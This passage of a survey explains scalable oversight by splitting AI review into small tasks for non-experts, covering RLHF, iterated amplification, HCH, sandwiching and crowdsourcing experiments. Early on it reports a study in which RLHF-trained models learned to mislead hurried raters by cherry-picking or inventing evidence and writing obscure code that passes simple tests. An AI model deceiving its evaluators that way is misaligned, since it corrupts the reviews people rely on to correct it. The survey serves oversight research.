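# Splitting AI oversight into small tasks for non-expert workers

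## Why divide oversight among people who cannot judge the whole?

Scalable oversight refers to ways of judging AI work that a person could not judge reliably unaided. One family of proposals divides the work among many people. Some jobs are too big for any one reviewer, such as checking a summary against a whole book, or reviewing a large codebase or weeks of logs from an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own). An organiser can cut such a job into pieces, give each piece to a different worker with one narrow question about it, and combine the answers into a verdict. The workers are typically non-experts, meaning people who lack the specialist knowledge or the time to judge the whole job. A unit is the smallest piece given to one worker. Decomposition is cutting the job into units whose answers help settle the whole, and aggregation is the rule that turns those answers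 into one verdict.

### What human judgements do in training

Developers use people's ratings both to train a language model and to help decide whether the finished model is good enough to use. The common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a set of model outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjust the language model until its outputs score well with the reward model. The raters are the only check on correctness in this process, so if they tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the training rewards it.

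Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people could judge models' outputs before and after RLHF. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes per question to choose the right answer from two, and ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The freelancers' rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance, when the question-answering model was trained with a reward model built for the task. The trained models had picked up habits that work on hurried reviewers. One cherry-picked or invented evidence, and the other wrote programs that were harder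 to read but passed the few simple tests a reviewer would think to write.

These were 7-billion-parameter models, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems, but the mechanism doesn't depend on size. It requires only raters who miss certain errors and training that pushes a model towards whatever they approve. The freelancers also had enough knowledge for the task, since other people, working without a time limit, had settled the right answers to the same passage questions.

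### Too long, or too specialised

A job can be too long for a reviewer to check, or it can require knowledge the reviewer lacks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents, which may act faster than a person can review or work outside the reviewer's field. Two definitions of scalable oversight emphasize different sides of this distinction. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) meant making good use of limited human oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, meant supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Length looks like the more pressing problem at present. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long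 before its content exceeds expert understanding.

Splitting a task helps when there is too much material for one person to read. Twenty people who each read one chapter can cover a book in the time one person needs for a chapter, though they may miss a contradiction between chapters 2 and 19. The person dividing the work may not need to read everything either. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of identifying the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. Answering requires understanding the whole document, but someone can often break the question into smaller ones after seeing only parts of the document, and continue until each question depends on an isolated fact.

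The case for splitting is much weaker when workers lack the necessary knowledge. If a derivation in quantum field theory is cut into forty steps, checking each step still requires knowing quantum field theory. Similarly, a student who can solve an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook has spent weeks building up the concepts, which a series of strangers with fifteen minutes each would have to write down and pass along. Splitting does help when the missing knowledge consists of separate facts that a worker can look up.

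It can also help where the knowledge exists but is scattered among specialists. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider multiple-choice questions that no single expert can answer. A cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease may still be able to say that it isn't a heart disease. So for each question they pick one of the K options at random and ask the specialist in charge of it whether that option is correct. Usually the specialist rules it out. An AI system that chose the right answer always avoids the option the specialist ruled out, and a system that chose a wrong answer still avoids it with probability (K−2)/(K−1). If A is the system's accuracy and q is the share of these questions on which it avoids the excluded option, then

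q = A + (1−A)(K−2)/(K−1), and so A = (K−1)q − (K−2).

With four options and q = 0.9, the system's accuracy is 0.7. At that accuracy, it takes about 3.9 exclusions to give as precise an estimate as one full answer. The method yields an average score over many questions and usually does not show whether a particular answer is right. It also needs specialists, each judging within their own field, so it offers little to a workforce of non-experts.

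Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) say in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that decomposition is useful as long as people can judge each subtask more reliably than the main task. The subtasks needn't be trivial, and some will still require judgements on which experts disagree. In AI safety research, which is the paper's subject, a subtask might be to decide how much one experiment on a specially built test model reveals about a different model. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far the condition holds for such work.

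### Factored cognition

Factored cognition extends the idea from sharing out reading to hard thinking in general. It is the hypothesis that such thinking can be done as many small, self-contained tasks by people or models that do not see the whole. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the research non-profit Ought, introduces it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer questions, and you can hand tasks to 100 assistants who are as able and motivated as you. They also have 15 minutes each, but they run so fast that their answers arrive at once. You could answer more questions with their help than alone. If each assistant also has 100 assistants, two layers make 10,100 helpers and three make over a million. Ought asks which tasks would still be out of reach.

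Christiano and colleagues illustrate the splitting with a comparison of two designs for a city's public transport. The question splits into which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. Cost splits again into construction, maintenance and disruption, and construction comes down to finding similar projects and estimating what they cost, which one person could do in an afternoon. In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), splitting continues until a human could reliably oversee the subtask. Combining the answers is harder, because somebody has to decide how much disruption now is worth how much convenience later, and none of the smallest subtasks settles that.

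Christiano and colleagues built a training method called iterated amplification on this structure. A person breaks a question into subquestions, passes these to copies of an AI assistant, and combines their answers into an answer to the original question. Developers then train a new assistant to give, in one go, the answer that the person and the copies reached. At first the assistant is useless and the person does all the work. Once it has learned to answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the next assistant learns to answer, and so on. Each time, the person only has to do one step of splitting and combining. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human answering with access to model M. In this notation, the core of the method is to train M repeatedly to imitate Amp(M).

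Experiments from 2018 support the idea that AI assistants can learn from problems split into smaller ones. Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, and had a hand-written program do the splitting instead of a person. The assistants learned to solve the problems almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, and they needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for the other models. Christiano and colleagues state that the results do not show whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

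If the process ran forever and every imitation were perfect, the result would be a structure called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". The definition is deliberately circular. A person has a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would if they had the machine. The person is therefore consulting a copy of themselves, who consults further copies, in an endless tree. Nobody can build HCH, but it defines what a person would conclude with unlimited help from people just like them, and so gives developers a target for the systems they can build. It is unsettled whether the tree would be both wise and capable. Having a cautious person at each node makes the tree more likely to stay true to that person's values, but also limits what it can do.

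A workforce of real people only roughly approximates such a tree, and in some respects it is at a disadvantage. Christiano and colleagues point out that copies of an assistant have no office politics or conflicting preferences. Inefficiency also matters less with copies, since ten that do only 10% better than one still provide something to learn from, while an employer might reasonably decide that a 10% improvement doesn't justify paying ten reviewers. Disappointing results from human workers are therefore weaker evidence against factored cognition with models than against the human schemes themselves.

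### Sandwiching

To test an oversight scheme, researchers need to know the right answers, and in the cases that matter most nobody does. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this that researchers call sandwiching. They choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people, the non-experts, and less capable than another, the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help or written materials. The experts then check how well the non-experts did. One of Cotra's examples is whether people with no medical training could get a model to give only sound medical advice without consulting a doctor or a textbook. If a method succeeds repeatedly under these conditions, researchers have some reason to trust it in cases that no expert can judge.

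Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used existing answer keys instead of experts. Their two sets of questions happen to match the two difficulties, lack of expertise and lack of time. Many of MMLU's exam questions need specialist knowledge. QuALITY's questions are about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. They could question a chat assistant freely.

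| Percentage of questions answered correctly | MMLU (knowledge) | QuALITY (length) |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The assistant raised an individual's score by 28 points on the stories and 18 on the exam questions. With only four people per task, the comparison is loose, but one would expect this difference if a shortage of time is easier to make up for than missing knowledge. Nobody divided the work among people, but some participants came up with a form of decomposition on their own. They asked the assistant about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation in between, which exposed inconsistencies.

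There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers do not. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant per task who had done very well unaided. When the group's vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which a person paired with a model did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

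Tasks that fit the design also become scarcer as models overtake experts. Bowkis and colleagues still recommend using it to test new oversight methods, on tasks that specialists find easy to judge and non-specialists find hard.

### Who reviews AI work in 2026

Much of the paid work of judging AI output goes through data companies. Mercor, one of the largest, pays 30,000 contractors a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Some of the work is general rating. For example, one former content marketer judged chatbot conversations on tone and on how well the chatbot followed instructions. Reporters for The Verge and New York Magazine interviewed this worker for an article that appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

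Other contractors work as specialists. People can run a program to see whether it works, but no such test exists for a financial analysis, so AI companies pay professionals to write rubrics, which are detailed checklists of what good work looks like. Fortune (2026) describes contractors using these rubrics to grade short tasks such as a financial memo or a legal brief. A rubric already divides one vague judgement into many narrow ones, although the same person usually sees the whole document.

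AI companies increasingly use models to review the work of other models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues quote staff who have stopped reading it. One OpenAI researcher wrote that there was "really no choice" but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read what the first had produced. Anthropic classed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 as led by its model Claude, with a person supervising and approving the output. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can approve output without understanding it, and they found no documented case of a leading AI company using debate, amplification or any similar oversight protocol in production.

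## How is a large review job cut into small units?

Suppose an AI system has written a 200-page, 100,000-word report on which climate policies a government should fund, and an official must decide whether to rely on it. No reviewer has the time to check all of it or the knowledge to check every chapter. The official can divide the job in at least six ways, and each gives workers something different to review.

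| Way of cutting | What one worker receives | What the worker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| By length | One page, with short summaries of the pages before it | Summarise the page and flag anything that looks wrong |
| By question | One sub-question, perhaps with no page of the report | Find out how effective it is to reduce food waste |
| By stage | One paragraph and one step of the work | Mark the sentence that most needs checking |
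| By criterion | The whole report and one item from a checklist | Decide whether every recommended policy has a cost per tonne of carbon |
| By claim | One sentence and the source it cites | Decide whether the source supports the sentence |
| By field of expertise | The parts that fall within one specialist's field | Judge whether the figures on crop losses are plausible |

Real projects often combine several of these.

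### By length

The simplest method splits a text into consecutive chunks. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used it at OpenAI to train a model to summarise novels. A program cuts the text into chunks of about 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), where possible at a chapter break or blank line. Each chunk gets a summary. The next step condenses each group of 10 to 13 summaries into one, and the process repeats until a single summary covers the book. An average book yields about 200 chunks and 20 second-level summaries, and usually needs two more levels.

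The climate report is about as long as one of these books, so a chunk would be roughly a page. The worker at the top would read perhaps three summaries, under 900 words in all, and none of the report itself.

Wu and colleagues had models write most of the summaries because using people throughout would have cost too much. A human labeller worked at one point in the tree, read the text there, and either wrote a summary or chose the better of two. Labellers compared a summary only with that text, which higher up the tree was itself a set of summaries. If a summary of page 40 contains a mistake, everyone further up treats it as correct. Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers to be able to consult the original, but the models of the time could not process enough text, and it would have made the labellers' work harder.

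Cutting by length also separates things that belong together. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by giving each worker the summaries of earlier passages. Another remedy is to overlap the pieces. Smus describes how CastingWords, a transcription company, did this with long audio recordings, so that a sentence broken at the end of one segment could appear whole in the next.

Pages of equal length can take very different amounts of work to review. One page of the climate report might be background that nobody disputes, and the next might have forty figures to check. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of this kind of variation on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Workers drew a box around every face in photographs that contained up to 14 faces. As the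 number of faces rose, workers drew less accurate boxes and missed more faces. If reviewers behave the same way, they will do their worst checking on the densest pages of a report.

### By question

An official can also split the job by starting from what they want to know. Wu and colleagues illustrate this method with the task of writing a climate report. The writer first needs a list of promising interventions, which leads to simpler questions such as how effective it is to reduce food waste. For a review of such a report, the top question might be whether it ranks the policies correctly. The questions below it would cover the evidence for each policy, its cost, and whether the report left out a better one. Splitting by question has an advantage over splitting by length here, because a worker who reads only page 73 can't notice that a policy is missing from the report.

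Cutting by length and cutting by question both follow the same general procedure, which Wu and colleagues give as a short program. In simplified form:

```
do_task(task, sub_answers):
    if task is small enough to answer, given sub_answers:
        return answer(task, sub_answers)
    else:
        subtask = choose one useful subtask
        new_answer = do_task(subtask, nothing yet)
        return do_task(task, sub_answers + new_answer)
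```

The procedure starts with the official's question and no sub-answers. The question is too big, so somebody picks one subtask, such as finding out which policy the report ranks highest. If the subtask is still too big, the procedure divides it in the same way. The procedure then returns to the official's question with the subtask's answer (say, reducing food waste). The question is still too big, so somebody picks another subtask, such as finding the strongest study of food waste. This continues until somebody can judge the ranking from the collected answers.

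The procedure handles only one sub-question at a time because later questions may depend on earlier answers. For example, nobody can examine the evidence for the top-ranked policy before learning which policy it is. This is slower because people who could have worked at the same time have to wait for each other.

For books, the two decisions in the program are mechanical. A passage is small enough if it is under a certain length, and the next subtask is always the next chunk. With a tree of questions, someone has to use judgement for both decisions, and a badly chosen question near the top can waste all the work below it.

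### By stage

A third approach is to divide the job by type of work. The best-known example is Find-Fix-Verify, which Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built into *Soylent*, a Microsoft Word add-in that sent passages to Mechanical Turk workers to shorten or proofread. Bernstein and colleagues had found that roughly 30% of the results were poor when workers could do the task however they liked. One worker, given a paragraph full of errors, inserted a single character. Another, asked to reword a phrase, replaced one word with a list of ten synonyms.

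The shortening tool works like this:

1. Find: ten workers read a paragraph and mark text that could be shorter. A passage goes forward if at least 20% of them mark it, which here means two people.
2. Fix: five workers see the passage highlighted in its paragraph. They can read the whole paragraph but rewrite only the passage.
3. Verify: five new workers vote to remove rewrites that have poor grammar or change the meaning. Nobody who wrote a rewrite can vote.

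Bernstein and colleagues argue against letting one person both find and fix a problem, even though it would be cheaper, because lazy workers would always choose the easiest problem and leave the rest untouched. For the climate report, ten workers could mark the sentences they trust least on a page. Five could then investigate each marked sentence and write down any objection, and five more could vote on the objections.

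The proofreading version found 33 of the 49 errors in five test texts and fixed 29 of them. Word's checker found 15. The 16 errors that workers missed matter most for oversight, because later stages cannot fix an error that nobody marks.

Bernstein and colleagues also concluded that workers are much better at checking text than at writing it, but their evidence is mixed. In proofreading, 28 of the 62 suggested corrections were ungrammatical, yet voters usually picked a good one. In the shortening trial, voters rejected 19 of the 37 ungrammatical rewrites, along with 15 sound ones, so they were wrong about roughly a quarter of the 126 rewrites. Picking the best of several corrections is probably easier than deciding whether each one is acceptable, and reviewing a report mostly involves the second task.

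Hettiachchi and colleagues describe another staged workflow, designed by Su and colleagues for drawing boxes around objects in images. One worker draws a single box, another checks it, and a third decides whether any objects still need boxes. Each task stays small however crowded the image is. On a page of the climate report, one worker could look for a single error, a second could confirm it, and a third could decide whether to continue. In the original experiment, the workflow correctly covered 97.9% of images with boxes, but the images came from a collection averaging only 1.5 objects per image.

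CrowdForge, a later system for Mechanical Turk, generalises the idea of stages. Smus, who built it, defines three kinds of task. A partition task splits one problem into several, a map task does one small unit of work, and a reduce task merges several results into one. For an encyclopedia article about New York City, one worker listed the section headings, others each contributed one fact under a heading, and another worker turned the facts for each heading into a paragraph. An article took about 36 tasks. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that these articles were rated higher and varied less in quality than articles by individual workers.

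CrowdForge can also split a problem along two dimensions at once. For a car-buying guide, one worker listed cars, another listed criteria such as safety, and each map task covered one cell in the resulting table. This method would suit the climate report, with policies as rows and evidence, cost and side effects as columns.

### By criterion

The official can also give each worker one item from a rubric. *Fix the report's problems* is hard to grade, but a worker can mark *every recommended policy has a cost per tonne* as true or false. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test for AI research agents, has 4,014 such self-contained items, about 20 for each task. The experts who wrote them gave each item a weight and recorded whether it was objective or a matter of opinion, and whether the user had explicitly asked for it.

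Some rubrics are far more detailed. *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI systems can replicate machine-learning research, arranges its requirements as a tree. The bottom of the tree has 8,316 requirements for 20 papers, or more than 400 per paper, and each is narrow enough to grade separately.

*Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, gives a grader the original question, the full answer and one criterion, with instructions to judge only that criterion. The grader still has to read the whole answer. If 20 people each check one item against the climate report, they may have to search 4,000 pages between them. This matters less when models do the grading, which is now common. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge reports against rubrics. An official who wants people to do the grading would first have to match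 each item with the relevant pages.

### By claim

A text can also be divided into separate statements of fact. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) define an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. They chose this unit because ordinary sentences were too big. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

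Min and colleagues tested the method on short biographies written by AI models. Freelancers split each biography into atomic facts, starting from a list drafted by the model InstructGPT. Other freelancers looked for each fact in Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score is the percentage of atomic facts that are supported, so irrelevant facts lower it. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 155 words and 35 facts. At that density, the climate report would have more than 22,000 facts to check, although biographies probably contain more facts per word than most writing.

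One response is to use larger units and check only some of them. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) keeps sentences whole, because splitting them further introduces mistakes, and fails a sentence if any part of it fails. The researchers sampled 40 sentences from each AI-written research report, favouring important and risky ones. PhD-level specialists then checked reports in their own fields, with the full report as context. On test claims with known answers, they were right only 60.8% of the time. Their accuracy reached 90.9% after four rounds in which an AI system challenged existing verdicts and the specialists decided which side had stronger evidence. A single claim can take hours to verify, so checking one sentence can still be a large task.

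A narrower question makes the work easier. In *DEER* (2025), two evaluators with a master's degree or similar experience in the subject checked 100 claims. Their agreement score on whether the cited document supported a claim was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The question was evidently clear to both, though they could still have agreed on wrong answers. Huang and colleagues object that this kind of check misses claims with no citation, and that a source can support a claim but be out of date. An official therefore has to choose between asking a question that non-experts can answer and asking whether the claim is true.

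Checking even one sentence against sources can involve a lot of material. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), the annotator also receives the report the sentence came from, the AI system's research plan, several pages of research notes and a list of sources. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) splits a report by length into segments, then extracts individual statements from each. An AI checker receives each statement with its segment and the original research task.

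### By field of expertise

The last method sends each part of the job to somebody who knows the subject. An agronomist would get the chapter on food waste and an electrical engineer the one on power grids. Yin and colleagues make the question as small as possible by having each specialist only confirm or rule out one possible answer. To use this for the climate report, the official would have to restate a finding as a multiple-choice question, such as which of four causes best explains a fall in emissions.

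Chapter headings are probably too coarse a guide to who should check what. Huang and colleagues warn that checking gets much harder when a claim is even slightly outside the checker's speciality. In their study, each specialist proposed six research questions and then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about, but an official with a finished report can't be so selective. The ranking of policies is even harder to assign, because no single field covers both food waste and grid storage.

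### Who does the cutting?

A fixed rule is predictable and takes little work to apply, but the results can depend on where the cuts fall. When Wu and colleagues moved the chunk boundaries at random, they got noticeably different summaries of the same book.

The workers can also divide the job themselves, as they do in CrowdForge's partition tasks. The organiser then doesn't have to foresee every subtask, but a careless worker can do a lot of damage. In one of the five New York articles, a poor outline spoiled the steps that followed. Combining several outlines may help. In a separate experiment, workers combined three people's outlines into one, and raters chose the combined version over the originals 61% of the time. Turkomatic, another system for Mechanical Turk, let workers carry out the whole recursive procedure, either doing a task or, if it was too big, dividing it into subtasks for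 other people.

A model can divide a job faster than people can, and Wu and colleagues note that it could learn to decide when to split a task and which subtasks to use. But if the model leaves a claim off its list, no worker will check that claim, and the workers' answers won't reveal the gap. Min and colleagues had people revise the model's list, which gave them a chance to notice missing claims.

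Designers usually write the rubrics, which takes a lot of time. Each *PaperBench* rubric took several weeks and the help of one of the paper's original authors. The 9,430 rubric items in DeepResearch Bench II needed more than 400 hours of expert review, according to *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*.

Designers also have to test what workers can manage. When CrowdForge's developers tried to turn a scientific paper into a news story, they first gave workers the full paper and asked for its most important finding. This was too much for the workers, who did better with only the abstract and an example based on another paper. The final design had 31 subtasks and used 262 judgements from workers. Bernstein and colleagues saw a related problem when people wrote their own instructions for workers. Misunderstandings typically arose when a task had two requirements. For example, some workers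 who were asked for a picture and for proof that its licence allowed reuse found only the picture.

This raises the question of how much a scheme should rely on its design and how much on its workers. The AI safety researcher William Saunders considered this question for HCH, an imaginary endless tree of people who consult other people, and described three ways to picture the person at each point in the tree.

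In the Mechanical Turk picture, a hired worker called Bob receives a question, thinks briefly, and either answers or sends subquestions to other workers. This is meant to be safe because Bob means well and reasons as humans do, and because others can read his messages. In the lookup table picture, a team of safety researchers led by Alice writes down 100 million possible questions in advance. For each one, the team specifies the subquestions and a simple program to combine the answers, so Bob has nothing left to decide. In the overseer's manual picture, Alice's team writes a manual on how to divide questions, studies how people like Bob apply it, and monitors his work. The team needs Bob only because the full table would be too long to write. Saunders compares this to translation, where training a translator is easier than listing every ten-word English sentence with its German equivalent.

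Saunders argues that the Mechanical Turk picture doesn't fully justify trusting HCH. As the tree grows, well-meaning workers might hand control to some unsafe process, perhaps without noticing. Only the design work that Alice's team does beforehand might prevent this.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied that the other two pictures lose part of the appeal of such schemes, which was that ordinary human reasoning might cope with problems nobody had foreseen. If Bob only follows Alice's rules, safety again depends on researchers spotting and solving every important problem in advance. Saunders partly agreed, but answered that a person with a manual can still correct some mistakes, such as a typing error in a question, which would defeat a lookup table. He conceded that this helps less when workers see very little at a time. Designers could also make the table more robust, for instance by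 including misspelt versions of questions and a thousand sanity checks.

Both arguments apply to the climate report. The experience with CrowdForge supports Saunders only on the point that design affects what workers can do, and it is not evidence about safety. Wei Dai's objection applies to any rubric written before its writer has read the report, because such a rubric will have no item for an unexpected error. A worker who reads the page may still notice the error, so it makes sense to give every worker somewhere to record it.

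### What makes a job separable?

A job divides well if workers can answer the units independently and if the answer to the whole follows from their answers. Ought describes the tasks in factored cognition as "mostly independent", but even small dependencies between units can cause problems. In one of Bernstein and colleagues' texts, two workers shortened the same sentence. One removed a remark in brackets and the other removed the main phrase, and the edits did not fit together. Min and colleagues found facts that became irrelevant because an earlier statement they depended on was unsupported.

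Novels can be even harder to split. Wu and colleagues point out that a detail in a mystery may seem unimportant until much later. Growing resentment between two characters may appear only in small signs, each too minor to be included in a chapter summary. The climate report could have the same problem if its author slightly favours one policy on every page. Each page might pass review, and only someone who had read many would notice the bias.

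Even when the answer for every unit is correct, the answer for the whole may not follow from them. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph about Dick Hanley, a name shared by more than one person. Wikipedia confirms every atomic fact, so the paragraph scores 100%, but it misleads readers because the facts do not all concern the same man. Min and colleagues say their score assumes that whether a source supports a fact is beyond dispute, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. The score also ignores omissions. These assumptions suit short biographies fairly well, but they suit the climate report less well, because a single wrong cost estimate could overturn its main recommendation even though a hundred wrong dates would not affect it.

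PaperBench uses rubrics in which a requirement counts as met whenever all the smaller requirements beneath it are met, so grading the bottom level is enough to settle the result. The climate report's emissions tables could have a rubric like this, since a table is right if every entry is right. For the report's ranking of policies, somebody would first have to decide how much weight to give to cost, speed and fairness.

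## Does splitting the work help non-experts, and what does it cost?

Splitting a job creates extra work because someone has to divide it, each worker has to understand the context of each piece, and someone has to combine the answers. To find out whether the benefits outweigh this extra work, researchers would need to give people the same job whole and in pieces, and few have done so. The cleanest comparison, from 2015, used clerical tasks unrelated to AI.

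### Sums, sorting and transcription

Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, in *Break It Down*, recruited 110 people in the United States through a company that supplies crowd workers, and paid them $3 each. Each person got one of three types of task:

- **Arithmetic (42 people).** Add up the prices of ten items on a receipt. In the split version, people saw one item at a time and added it to a running total.
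- **Sorting (28 people).** Put seven lines of numbers in order, according to how many odd numbers each line contains. In the split version, people compared two lines at a time, and a program worked out the order from their choices.
- **Transcription (40 people).** Type out about 30 seconds of an audiobook of Aesop's fables. In the split version, the recording came as five clips of about six seconds, cut at natural pauses.

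Everyone did their task four times in random order: whole and in pieces, with and without interruptions.

People made fewer errors on all three types of task when they worked in pieces. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that people got about 10% of arithmetic answers wrong with whole receipts and 5% with split ones. The arithmetic difference is too uncertain to be convincing by itself, but the result is convincing for the three tasks taken together. On average, 77% of people preferred working in pieces, and they rated the mental workload 6 to 9% lower.

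Splitting an arithmetic task into pieces made it slower. Cheng and colleagues say it took about 42 seconds longer than the 55 seconds it took whole, although their regression table implies a gap of about 19 seconds. The extra time went on typing, since people entered a running total after every item instead of one total at the end. Typing the running total may also have reduced mistakes, because people no longer had to hold it in their heads. If so, a faster version of the split task might lose some of the accuracy.

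Sorting also took longer when it was split into pieces, but transcription did not, probably because people were already splitting it themselves. Few people can type as fast as a narrator reads, so those given the whole recording started, paused or stopped it a median of 5.3 times. Those given five separate clips did so a median of 10.2 times, where the minimum was ten.

The interruptions were short sums that appeared eight times during a task. They slowed people down on the whole receipt but had little effect on the split tasks, perhaps because a person working in small steps is usually near the end of one. The evidence for this difference across all three tasks is weak (p < 0.10).

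Each person in this experiment did all the pieces alone, so nobody had to pick up a stranger's half-finished work, and the running total carried forward everything that mattered. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of narrower steps without most of the drawbacks of dividing work among people. Cheng and colleagues also expect the benefit to depend on the size of the task. Someone sorting three lines can probably keep them all in mind, so splitting the task would only slow them down.

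### Summaries of whole books

In OpenAI's 2021 book project, Wu and colleagues had a different aim, which was to train a model on human judgements of a task that takes people a very long time. On average, their labellers needed more than 12 hours to read a book and more than an hour to summarise it. The tree described earlier, with about 200 short passages at the bottom and summaries of summaries above them, let a labeller contribute something useful in minutes.

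The labellers wrote summaries as demonstrations, and the model, a version of GPT-3, first learned to imitate them. The labellers also chose between pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers then used these comparisons for RLHF.

Training began with the opening passages of each book and moved up the tree once the summaries of those passages looked reasonable. Starting higher would have wasted the labellers' time, because at the upper levels they worked from the model's earlier summaries. Labellers agreed with each other less often when those summaries were incoherent.

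Wu and colleagues estimate that labellers needed two and a half minutes to read a passage at the bottom of the tree, four to write a summary and one and a half to compare two summaries. Labellers usually made three comparisons per passage, so each comparison took about two minutes, including its share of the reading time. Tasks higher up the tree took 10 to 15 minutes. Labelling a whole book would have taken over 50 times as long as labelling a typical task. In the time it took to collect 100,000 labels, the team could have obtained summaries of at most 2,000 books.

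The fiftyfold saving compares one label on one unit with one label on a whole book, so it leaves out the work of producing the rest of the tree. At the labellers' own pace, summarising 200 passages by hand would take nearly 22 hours, and the 20 summaries on the next level would take another three to five. That is about twice as long as having one person read the book and summarise it. Most of the difference comes from writing 200 small summaries that the single reader doesn't need. Many workers could finish sooner than one, but they would take longer than an even split of the hours, because each also needs the summaries of earlier passages. The project saved labour because a model produced the rest of the tree.

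Wu and colleagues tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which it could not have seen in training. Two labellers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Labellers sometimes gave human-written summaries the same scores, but the model's average was well below the human average. Many of its summaries read like a list of events. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the output of any single step in the tree, because mistakes lower in the tree carried into the steps above.

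More training at the top of the tree did not fix this. Models trained only on the first section of each book did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree, and the last full-tree model was worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain the drop and did not rule out a bug.

The project shows that people can supply useful training data for a book they haven't read. It doesn't show whether judgements of pieces are better or worse than judgements of the whole. The researchers didn't train a second model on whole-book labels for comparison because they considered it infeasible.

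Some of the design is no longer necessary. The GPT-3 models could process only 2,048 tokens at once, and a 100,000-word novel is roughly 65 times as long. Leading models can now process a whole novel, so they don't need a tree to write the summary. A labeller who doubts a summary can also ask a model what the original text says, which Wu and colleagues wanted but could not offer. But a person still needs 12 hours to read the book, and the tree still helps them trace an isolated fact in the final summary to the passage it came from.

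### Repairing faulty programs

*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest gains for non-experts. The researchers asked people to repair programs that GPT-4 had written for programming contests. They chose 30 problems at random from those on which GPT-4's program failed at least one test.

The workers were 30 Python programmers, mainly college students, who earned $30 an hour. Eleven counted as experts because they could solve the hard problems on LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and six of them had won medals at national or international olympiads. The 19 non-experts could solve LeetCode's medium problems but rarely its hard ones. These non-experts were still competent programmers, so the results are little evidence about novices or people who can't program.

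Each worker received a problem, some sample tests and a faulty program, and could edit and run the program freely. The program was either GPT-4's original or a version that a model had reorganised into separate functions, each with a description of its subtask. The reorganised program had to give the same outputs as the original on the test cases, so it contained the same mistakes.

| Programs that passed every test after repair | Original program | Split program |
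|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Splitting the programs helped experts and non-experts each repair about ten more of the 30 programs. Non-experts with split programs did slightly better than experts without them. Splitting also made non-experts faster, and they passed an average of 68% of tests after 12 minutes instead of 40. Nearly all the benefit came on hard problems, and splitting made little difference on problems that non-experts could fix in under 25 minutes.

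It is unclear why the paper gives times of over an hour for unassisted repairs, since the instructions told workers they could stop once they had spent more than 30 minutes on a problem. The exact speed-up is therefore somewhat uncertain, and the accuracy figures matter more here.

How a program was split mattered a great deal. Wen and colleagues also tried a simple rule that put every loop and every if-statement into its own function. This produced the most pieces and the simplest ones, but it gave workers much less help. The version in the table came from a method that learned from earlier repairs. For each way of splitting a program, the researchers measured its "assistive value":

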